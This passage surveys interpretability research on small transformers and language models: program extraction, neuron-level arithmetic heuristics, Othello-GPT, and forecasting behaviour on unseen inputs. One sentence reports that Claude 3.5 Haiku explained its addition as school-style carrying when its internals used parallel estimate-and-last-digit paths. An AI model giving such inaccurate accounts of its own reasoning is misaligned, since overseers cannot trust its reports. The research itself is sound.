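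The match figures also don't show whether the programs generalize to inputs longer than those used to extract them. The researchers tested each program on new random inputs, but these had the same range of lengths, up to 150, as the inputs used for extraction. The networks themselves did generalize from short inputs to long ones. A harder test would be to extract a program using only inputs of up to 50 tokens and then compare it with the network on longer ones.

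The programs were fairly stable. For 10 of 21 networks, every pruning run that met the 90% criterion produced the same program. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter also all yielded the same program, even though pruning had left seven different circuits. Two of these circuits may use different heads for the same operation, but the code does not show this difference.

A successful extraction is better evidence about the network than code written from its outputs alone, since most of the program comes from the network's own weights. But the program is still an imperfect record of the network, because the procedure can retrain an MLP to split it into simpler ones, and it adjusts some matrices to make them sparse while training them on the task itself. Pruning is meant to find a program that is sufficient for the behaviour, so it can also remove backup components.

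### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues attribute the method's failures on networks that did not generalize to the networks themselves, which probably rely on something more tangled than a short program. They acknowledge that the method can also fail on a network that does contain a short program, for example if that program depends on layer normalization.

This seems a real possibility for the five formal languages where the network generalized but the extraction failed. All five networks were 100% accurate at every length tested, and each extraction failed because replacing layer normalization with a constant changed the outputs too much. One of the networks had learned balanced parentheses nested at most three deep. The researchers did extract programs for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12. The depth-4 program compares the shares of opening and closing parentheses. It allows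 another opening parenthesis if fewer than four are open, a closing one if any are open, and the end of the string if none are. A program for depth 3 would need only a different threshold. The network may use some other method, but the task clearly has a short solution in D-RASP.

Another of the five languages contains every string of the symbols 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. An ordinary program needs to remember only one bit, whether the most recent symbol other than 2 was a 0. Earlier theoretical work predicts that C-RASP, a closely related language, can't express this rule. The failed extraction fits that prediction, but the task does have a simple program, since a finite state machine of the kind that MIPS produces could describe it in two states.

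The result also depends on the range of input lengths. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but did badly on long ones, and repeated the first pruning stage using only short inputs. Three of them now met the 90% criterion. They had failed originally because a match was required on long inputs, where the networks' behaviour had broken down. For the other three, the match stayed near zero even on short inputs, which they handled almost perfectly, so they are much better candidates for networks without a short program.

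The experiment with ten random starts per task is another check on the link between generalizing and yielding a program:

| Task | Networks that generalized | Networks that yielded a program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
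| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, distinct tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Generalizing and yielding a program usually go together, but at least three networks that didn't generalize still yielded a program, and at least three that did generalize yielded none. A program from a network that doesn't generalize can be especially useful if it reproduces the network's mistakes, because it may show where they come from.

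The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation is a test that left layer normalization in place. Even then, removing more than a few connections from the networks that hadn't generalized usually changed their behaviour, so layer normalization can't be the only obstacle. A short program in some other language might still describe these networks, since a rule that is simple to write down can involve many connections.

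### Between these networks and a large language model

MIPS and the Discrete Transformer can't be applied directly to an existing language model because both begin by training a special network. D-RASP takes an ordinary transformer, but several problems that are manageable in a small network become serious in a large one.

One problem is size. The count that gives 16 million lines for four layers of four heads gives about 6 × 10³² lines for GPT-2 small. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but it works only if most of the connections are irrelevant. A large vocabulary causes a similar problem. The program for copying strings without repeated pairs uses a variable with one entry for every combination of three tokens. The 16 numbers in that task give 4,096 combinations, not counting the markers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 125 trillion.

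Most current models also represent positions differently from GPT-2, and their layer normalization may matter more than it does in networks trained on one simple task. Baroni and colleagues found in 2025 that they could fine-tune language models to do without layer normalization's division step, with little loss in performance. An analyst could extract a program from the fine-tuned model, but would have to check that the fine-tuning had not changed the mechanism.

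The most basic difficulty is deciding what the program should match. A language model performs a vast number of tasks, unlike a network that only copies lists. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, but they think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks, since induction heads do much the same as the copying program. To test this, an analyst would first have to isolate the part of the model that handles one task, and that part may not follow a single rule.

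## Describing networks that combine many heuristics

When no short program fits a network, an analyst can write down the many small rules it uses. Each rule is a heuristic that applies to some inputs and supports some answers but does not solve the whole task. For example, rejecting every string of parentheses that begins with a closing one catches some unbalanced strings and misses others. For each rule, the analyst should give the condition that triggers it, the answers it supports and how strongly it supports them. The analyst must also explain how the network adds up this support, because the rules often support different answers.

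Arithmetic is the best-studied case. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. Several later studies, some of them on the same models, described the same ability as more orderly.

### Adding up the support for an answer

Nikankin and colleagues use "226 - 68 =" as their running example. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose two more neurons, invented here for illustration, are also active. One raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, and the other raises the logits of numbers from 140 to 165. The correct answer, 158, is the only number whose logit all three neurons raise.

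The network doesn't look for an answer that satisfies every rule, though. Each neuron adds something to the logit of each answer r:

support for r = Σ_n activation_n(a, b) × w_n(r)

Here a and b are the two numbers in the problem, and w_n(r) is how strongly neuron n promotes r when it is active. If each rule is worth one point, the totals are:

| Answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Total |
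|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, scores one point more than any other number. If the neuron for 140 to 165 fails, 158 ties with 168 and 178. If the last-digit neuron fails, all 16 numbers from 150 to 165 tie. Real neurons contribute unequal amounts, so a reader needs the weights to predict what happens when one rule fails or two conflict.

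The formula also leaves out that neurons responding to only one of the two numbers, such as those that activate when the first is even, often write information for later neurons instead of promoting answers directly. Nikankin and colleagues call these indirect heuristics. A complete list would have to include which later rules depend on them.

### From a circuit to a list of rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with numbers from 0 to 300. They looked for the circuit using only problems that the model solved correctly.

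In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP layer adds information about each number, such as whether it is greater than 100. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Six heads are enough for every operation except multiplication, which needs 20.

This circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96. The score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so it isn't the percentage of answers the circuit gets right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the circuit's answer is wrong.

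The researchers then ranked the individual neurons by their effect on the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, this gives 3,200 neurons to describe. From looking at when such neurons are active, the researchers defined five kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | the result is between 240 and 270 |
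| Remainder | the first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | the tens digit of the result is 6 |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same, so their difference is 0 |
| Several results (division only) | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

To check whether a neuron follows a particular rule, they proceeded as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. If the rule is about the result, multiply each activation by how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer to that problem.
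3. Count the pairs that the rule covers, and call this number k.
4. Take the k pairs with the highest values. If the rule covers at least 60% of them, the neuron matches the rule.

For example, 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions with a non-negative result have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron matches this rule if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 pairs are among them. One neuron can match several rules, and 91% of the top neurons matched at least one.

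A neuron can match its label only loosely. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 has the label "the result is a multiple of 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most strongly, including 192, 384 and 96, are all multiples of 16. Someone who relied on the label would expect the neuron to promote 184, which is a multiple of 8 but not of 16, as strongly as 192.

### What happens without the rules

Nikankin and colleagues next removed all the neurons that matched one rule. They tested the model on 200 problems it had solved before, 100 that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on the covered problems, and by less on the others. The same neurons were missing in both cases, so the number removed can't explain the difference.

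The model still solved most of the covered problems. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons: neurons don't always respond when their rule applies, and other rules also support the right answer. They therefore ran a second test, removing neurons from all the rules that apply to a given problem. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even early in training.

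These results show that the neurons matter for the problems their labels describe, but they are weaker evidence that the network calculates by combining independent rules. The researchers chose which neurons to remove using the correct result of each problem as well as the two numbers. If a network first worked out the sum by some other method, and its later neurons only turned this sum into an answer, removing the neurons that promote the right answer would be just as damaging.

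### Other accounts of how language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent a number on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix. They concluded that the models add positions around each circle, as small networks do in the clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 gives a last digit of 5, and the circle with period 100 gives 95.

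In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. To test the helical fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activation for one of the numbers being added with the fitted helix. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the helix for the sum was a worse fit in Llama 3.1 8B. They accept that the clock could be "one method of an ensemble".

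Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found two parallel paths for adding two numbers. In one example, the first path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the second uses a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model needs no separate step for carrying as long as its estimate is off by less than 5. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1.

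Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models do arithmetic digit by digit. They looked for groups of neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, then swapped each group's activations between problems. For 347 + 231 = 578, using the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. About 60% of the neurons in a typical layer belonged to one of these groups.

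Baeumel and colleagues mainly tested problems that don't involve carrying. When they swapped in units neurons from one that does, 347 + 415, the units digit of the answer usually changed but the tens digit didn't increase. Separate groups of neurons for each digit would therefore give 85 for 36 + 59, so some other mechanism must add the missing 10.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B to a module of 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for dates and times. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The neurons form groups that handle different periods. For 36 + 59, one group determines that the sum is odd, another that it is a multiple of 5, and another that it ends in 5, while groups with longer periods narrow down its size.

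Removing these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. However, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer the model towards a chosen month. Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the work, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

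### Where the accounts really disagree

| Account | Models | Problems | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many heuristics | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | four operations, 0 to 300 | removing neurons |
| Helix and clock | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | addition, 0 to 99 | replacing activations with a fitted curve |
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | addition, 0 to 99 | attribution graphs and changes to features |
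| Digit by digit | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B | three-digit addition and subtraction, mostly without carrying | swapping groups of neurons |
| Base-10 module | Llama 3.1 8B | addition up to 100 + 100, months, weekdays, hours | swapping subspaces and removing neurons |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of problems. GPT-J solved only 23% of the additions in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. It solved 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers up to 99 and an instruction to output only a number. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. Both studies could be right about the problems they tested.

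They do differ on which remainders matter. The circles in GPT-J have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which are natural choices for decimal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues' rules also include remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. Nikankin and colleagues dropped the divisors 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neurons matched them, so some neurons presumably did match 7, 11 and 13. A neuron that really depends on the remainder after division by 7 would be hard to explain with the four circles.

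The most important disagreement is about whether the rules work independently or depend on a sum that the network has already computed. Many of the labels do little to settle this, because a label such as "the result is between 150 and 180" doesn't specify how the neuron gets that information. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same classification to neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition in symbols, word problems and code. For problems in symbols, 79% of the labels concern the result.

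Evidence from the other studies favours a shared sum, at least in part. In GPT-J, neurons up to layer 18 mostly depend on the two separate numbers, and later ones mostly depend on their sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues could change the starting month with almost perfect success just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the model had already combined the month with the number of months to add. When they inserted the result of a month problem into an ordinary addition after this point, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Later neurons that worked only from the original two numbers would have counteracted this change.

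On this view, many neurons on Nikankin and colleagues' list help turn a sum into an answer. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 is in layer 24, well after the addition module. One could test this view directly by replacing the sum after layer 18 and checking whether such neurons respond to the new value. They should respond if they use a shared sum, but not if they compute independently from the original numbers.

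A heuristic can therefore be one piece of a larger algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues looked at neurons from their digit groups and found the same kinds of pattern as Nikankin and colleagues had. One neuron in the units group responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999. Each looks like an isolated rule, but together with the others in its group it helps determine one digit. The comparison was small and informal, so it doesn't show that most of the 3,200 neurons fit into such groups.

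Feucht and colleagues give a clearer example. Two of their 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Removing both shifted probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. An analyst who saw only these two neurons would probably call them parity heuristics. That description would be correct but would omit that they sharpen the output of an addition module.

### A network that plays Othello

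Rule lists also describe Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that reads the moves of an Othello game and predicts which moves are legal next. A legal move in Othello traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour.

In 2024, researchers reported that the network seems to compute the state of the board from many local rules. One neuron applies the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The network doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't take into account who owns B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct the errors.

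Other neurons recognise the 1,036 arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. The researchers scored neurons with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if a neuron misses its arrangements or responds to others. In just three layers, neurons scoring above 0.99 covered 75% of the arrangements. Removing such neurons in the middle layers made the corresponding move less likely, by 1.5% on average, and barely affected other moves. Removing them in the last layer made the move more likely, so there the neurons suppress it.

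The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a short algorithm, but a reader of their report suggested why it might not. To know which pieces a move flips, a player needs the board as it stood before that move. A transformer processes all positions in a text at the same time, layer by layer. By the time it has worked out an earlier board, it is too late to use that board to work out the current one. Rough rules that are usually right may be the best such a network can do in a few layers, even though a person can state the rules of the game in a few sentences.

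### When a list of rules explains something

A long enough list can match any data, so its author should compare it with simpler alternatives, such as a lookup table. If order doesn't matter, there are 45,451 additions with numbers from 0 to 300, so a table would have about 14 times as many entries as the list of 3,200 neurons. For multiplication, only about 2,900 pairs have a product below 1,000, the limit for Llama 3 8B, so the list is longer than the table. Merging neurons that follow the same rule would shorten the list, but writing out how strongly each neuron supports each answer would make it far longer.

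In Othello, the full set of 1,036 arrangements provides a similar baseline. There were 610 neurons with scores above 0.99, so a list of them is only modestly shorter than a list of the arrangements, but it also includes which neuron recognises what, which the rules of the game don't.

The labels also need a comparison with chance. Under Nikankin and colleagues' test, a neuron that responds at random would score about as high as the share of problems that the rule covers. The same threshold of 0.6 is therefore much easier to reach for broad rules:

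| Rule | Score expected by chance | Share of the way from chance to perfect at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction result from 150 to 180 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| First number ends in 8 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| First number from 0 to 100 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| First number is even | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule, since the remainder rules alone have 83 versions for each of the two numbers and the result. Nikankin and colleagues estimated false matches by hand to set the threshold. Running the whole procedure on neurons that have no effect on arithmetic would give a more convincing baseline. If 80% of those neurons also matched a rule, the 91% figure would mean little.

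A good label should also fit when the same problem is worded differently. Naganna and colleagues classified the same neurons separately on symbols, word problems and code. On average, only 30.6% received exactly the same kinds of label in all three formats. The overlap between two formats was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above chance. Overlap can be high without an exact match because a neuron can have several kinds of label. If it has two kinds in one format and the same two plus a third in another, the overlap is 0.67. Even an exact match is a fairly weak standard, since remainders after division by 2 and by 7 count as the same kind of label.

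The neurons carried over better than their labels did. Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama 3 8B solved when written as code or words but got wrong when written in symbols, and copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The shared neurons can therefore carry the right answer across formats, but the activations came from a run that had already found that answer, so the test can't show which rules produced it.

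The hardest test of a list of heuristics is whether it predicts the model's mistakes, because the short program `a + b` already predicts every correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. They expected that fewer heuristics might apply to the failures, but on average more did. Total support for the right answer was slightly lower in the failures, so the list only weakly predicts which problems the model will get wrong. It might predict better if the analyst also calculated the support for wrong answers. For 226 − 68, the model is right as long as 158 has more support than 168, even if 158 has little support.

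Rules may be more useful for predicting the kind of mistake a model makes. If the last-digit rules work but the range rules are too weak, wrong answers should tend to be off by 10, as when 158 ties with 168. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers to additions, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain the same errors with the circle of period 10, which gives equal support to numbers 10 apart, so the pattern doesn't favour either account.

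The months task does give the base-10 module an advantage over a list of arithmetic rules. Llama 3.1 8B often gives the wrong month on questions such as which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues moved the internal result from such failed questions into an ordinary addition, and in 63% of cases the model output the correct sum (30 in this example). In those cases, the addition had worked, and the error arose when the model converted the sum to a month. An analyst with only a list of arithmetic rules would have looked for the error in the addition.

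## Predicting behaviour on inputs the analyst has not used

Predicting which inputs will cause an error is harder than finding the source of one that has already happened. An analyst can apply this harder test to any form of explanation by using the explanation to predict the network's output on new inputs and then running the network. The test changes nothing inside the network, so the result can't be a side effect of an intervention. The main difficulty is finding inputs that would expose a wrong explanation.

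### Strings that tell rules apart

Suppose a network has learned to accept some strings of parentheses and reject others. An analyst considers two rules:

- Counting: accept a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- Nesting: also require that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

If every training string satisfies both rules or neither, an analyst can't use the training data to tell the rules apart. The rules give different results on the string "())(". The counting rule accepts it because it has two parentheses of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because the first three symbols include two closing parentheses but only one opening one.

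That single string is not enough if the network might be doing something else, such as looking only at the first symbol.

| String | Counting | Nesting | First symbol is "(" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) – training | accept | accept | accept |
| ((() – training | reject | reject | accept |
|)( – new | accept | reject | accept |
| ))(( – new | accept | reject | reject |

A network that compares the number of opening and closing brackets accepts both "())(" and "))((". One that checks the nesting rejects both, and one that uses the first symbol accepts "())(" but rejects "))((". Both strings are therefore needed to tell the three rules apart.

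The same reasoning applies to labels for single neurons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model that has seen only male doctors and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish word for "the". The neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would show which, but more sentences about male doctors would not.

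### A protocol for held-out prediction

1. Finish the explanation and freeze it, including a statement of which inputs it covers.
2. List the rival explanations and choose new inputs on which they disagree.
3. Write down the predicted output for every input before running the network on it. If the explanation gives no answer, record that too.
4. Make predictions for the same inputs with simple baselines that don't use the explanation.
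5. Run the full network and score all the predictions, with separate scores for each kind of input.
6. If the results lead to a revised explanation, test it on another set of inputs.

The analyst should score inputs on which rival explanations agree separately from those on which they disagree, because a combined score can hide a failure. The analyst should also run the full network rather than the isolated circuit, because ablating the rest of the network can change the circuit's behaviour, as happened with S2 hacking in the indirect-object task.

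A suitable baseline depends on what the analyst is predicting. For a network that is usually right, one baseline is to predict the correct answer every time. To predict when the network will be wrong, the analyst can use its confidence as a baseline. Another baseline, which is hard to beat, is to read the input and output without any internal information. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that tools for reading activations gave AI agents no advantage over this baseline.

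### Forecasting which rule a network will use

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on parenthesis strings that fit both the counting rule and the nesting rule. The networks had one to three layers and differed in random starting weights, order of training data and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings.

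The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of each symbol but break the nesting rule. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, though only three rejected them all. Another 18 formed a separate cluster that judged strings by their first symbol. These 18 could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of those that should be rejected.

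All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar stage during training before they settled on counting. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the rule comes from a leftover circuit, which the network has learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. An analyst who studied such a network only on familiar strings could correctly conclude that it does not use the first symbol on those strings, but still mispredict its behaviour on new ones.

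To forecast which rule a network would follow on new strings, Li and colleagues looked at where each attention head attends from the marker at the end of the string. Some heads separate the positions at which closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, and predicted that a network with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule.

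Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

Li and colleagues compared this forecast with two others. One used general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, without reference to nesting. The other used only the network's depth, width and weight decay. They scored all three with AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. For example, if two networks that follow the rule score 0.9 and 0.6, and two that break it score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC-ROC is 0.75,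 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained with familiar settings, an analyst can predict behaviour better by looking up the settings than by examining the internals. The internals become useful when the settings are new and the simple baseline is close to guessing. The general statistics do at least as well as the hierarchical heads in both columns. These results therefore show that attention patterns contain useful information, but not that an analyst has to interpret them in terms of nesting to use it.

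A 2026 revision of the paper also covers 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In training sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

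The researchers looked for heads that, on familiar sentences, attend to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% mostly used the main auxiliary on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did so. By these percentages, 53 of the 79 models mostly used the main auxiliary, so predicting this for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Basing the prediction on whether a model has such a head raises this to 72%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the raw figures.

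### Predictors that are not mechanisms

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads predict the rule because they help carry it out. They forced all the attention heads in a network to attend equally to every earlier position. In the question-forming models, they altered only the predictive heads, and behaviour on new sentences hardly changed.

The parenthesis networks had two main kinds of hierarchical head, both more common in networks that follow the nesting rule. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the positions that break the rule. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with too many closing parentheses, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Removing the attention patterns from networks with violation-detecting heads made them follow the rule less, as expected, but removing them from networks with sign-matching heads made them follow it more. Altering heads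 one at a time gave the same result. Sign-matching heads therefore seem to work against the rule, even though their presence predicts that a network follows it.

This result holds for heads that show a sign-matching pattern on new strings. When heads were instead classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecasts above, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. The two sets of sign-matching heads differ because a quarter of those identified on familiar strings attended to violations on new ones. The evidence that a predictive head can suppress its rule is therefore strongest for heads whose behaviour on new strings the analyst has already observed.

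Even so, accurate predictions do not establish a mechanism. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. The link can be useful to a doctor, but changing a patient's hair colour would not change how the drug works. Sign-matching heads may likewise be a by-product of learning the nesting rule. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that a theory of training should make predictions, but that a curve fitted to past results can predict well without explaining anything.

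An ablation that has little effect is also weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The networks may have backups that work on familiar strings and fail on others. The effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of only 0.24, so an analyst who ablates components only on familiar inputs may draw the wrong conclusion about their role elsewhere.

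### Forecasting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal mechanisms in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They studied one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct after they changed a task's wording or format.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variables that it needs for the task. For indirect-object identification, the causal model has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method works as follows:

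1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar sentences to find where the model stores this variable.
2. Run interchange interventions on this variable, with the new sentence as the source and several familiar sentences that the model answered correctly as the bases.
3. Check whether each output changes as the causal model predicts. If the inserted value means "first", a sentence that introduces Mary and then John should now produce "Mary".
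4. Use the share of matches as the score. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the variable properly on the new sentence.

To predict the result of step 3, the analyst needs to know whether the inserted value should mean "first" or "second". Huang and colleagues allow the analyst to infer this from the new sentence or from the model's answer to it. An analyst who can infer it from the sentence already knows the right answer and could compare it with the model's. If the analyst relies on the model's answer, a model that clearly computes the wrong position can still get a high score.

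Their other method, value probing, takes less compute because it doesn't require these extra runs. The analyst trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to recognise the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the activations that store it. The score for a new input is the classifier's confidence in its most likely value. Confidence should be low if the activation lies between the usual values or far outside their range.

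Huang and colleagues used five tasks, which were indirect-object identification, PriceTag (judging whether a price lies within a range), RAVEL (recalling facts), MMLU (a knowledge test) and UnlearnHP (following instructions). Half of the answers in each test set were wrong, so always predicting "correct" would have been right only half the time. The table shows the AUC-ROC for six of their ten changes. The confidence column gives the best of four versions of that baseline, and the next column gives the results for a classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from activations at the last token of the prompt.

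| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object: names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL: different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
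| MMLU: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP: rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and raised AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller or absent on familiar inputs. On the original PriceTag prompts, for example, it scored 0.907 and the last-token classifier scored 0.955. An analyst who compared the two only on those prompts would have chosen the classifier, which did much worse when the currency changed.

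The results also depended on how the researchers read the answer. For PriceTag with a different currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when they extracted the answer from the output, but 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the first few tokens. Value probing was less reliable, scoring 0.870 on PriceTag with typing errors but 0.611 on indirect objects with names in another language, where confidence did better.

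These comparisons don't isolate the effect of causal role, because counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in both its method and the activations it uses. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on activations that store a causal variable and on others that don't. Averaged over the ten changes, the AUC-ROC was 0.78 for the causal activations and 0.68 for the others. But when the researchers rephrased the indirect-object sentences, the causal activations did worse, with 0.665 against 0.749.

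A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Locations in the model with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions of whether its answer was right, but this trend didn't hold when that accuracy was close to 1. Some early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes the values there correctly even when its final answer is wrong. For example, a model may identify both names correctly and then choose the wrong one.

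### When causal role matters

Li and colleagues found useful predictors with no supporting causal role, whereas Huang and colleagues found that causal features usually predicted better. These findings are compatible because the two groups made different kinds of forecast.

Li and colleagues compared many networks and predicted the general behaviour of each one without running it on new inputs. A by-product of training can predict this behaviour well if the conditions that lead to the nesting rule also tend to produce the by-product. The predictions were less accurate in new training settings, as one would expect if the link between the by-product and the rule depends partly on how the networks were trained.

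Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model, using methods that first run the model on the new input and examine its activations. A feature may accompany right answers in familiar prompts only because of how those prompts are worded. If the wording changes, the feature may no longer accompany right answers. This is less likely for a feature that the model uses to produce the answer.

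An analyst with only one network to explain usually can't establish the kind of correlation that Li and colleagues used, because that requires many similar networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known. In that case, evidence that a feature has a causal role is a good reason to expect it to remain useful, but this still needs testing on new inputs.

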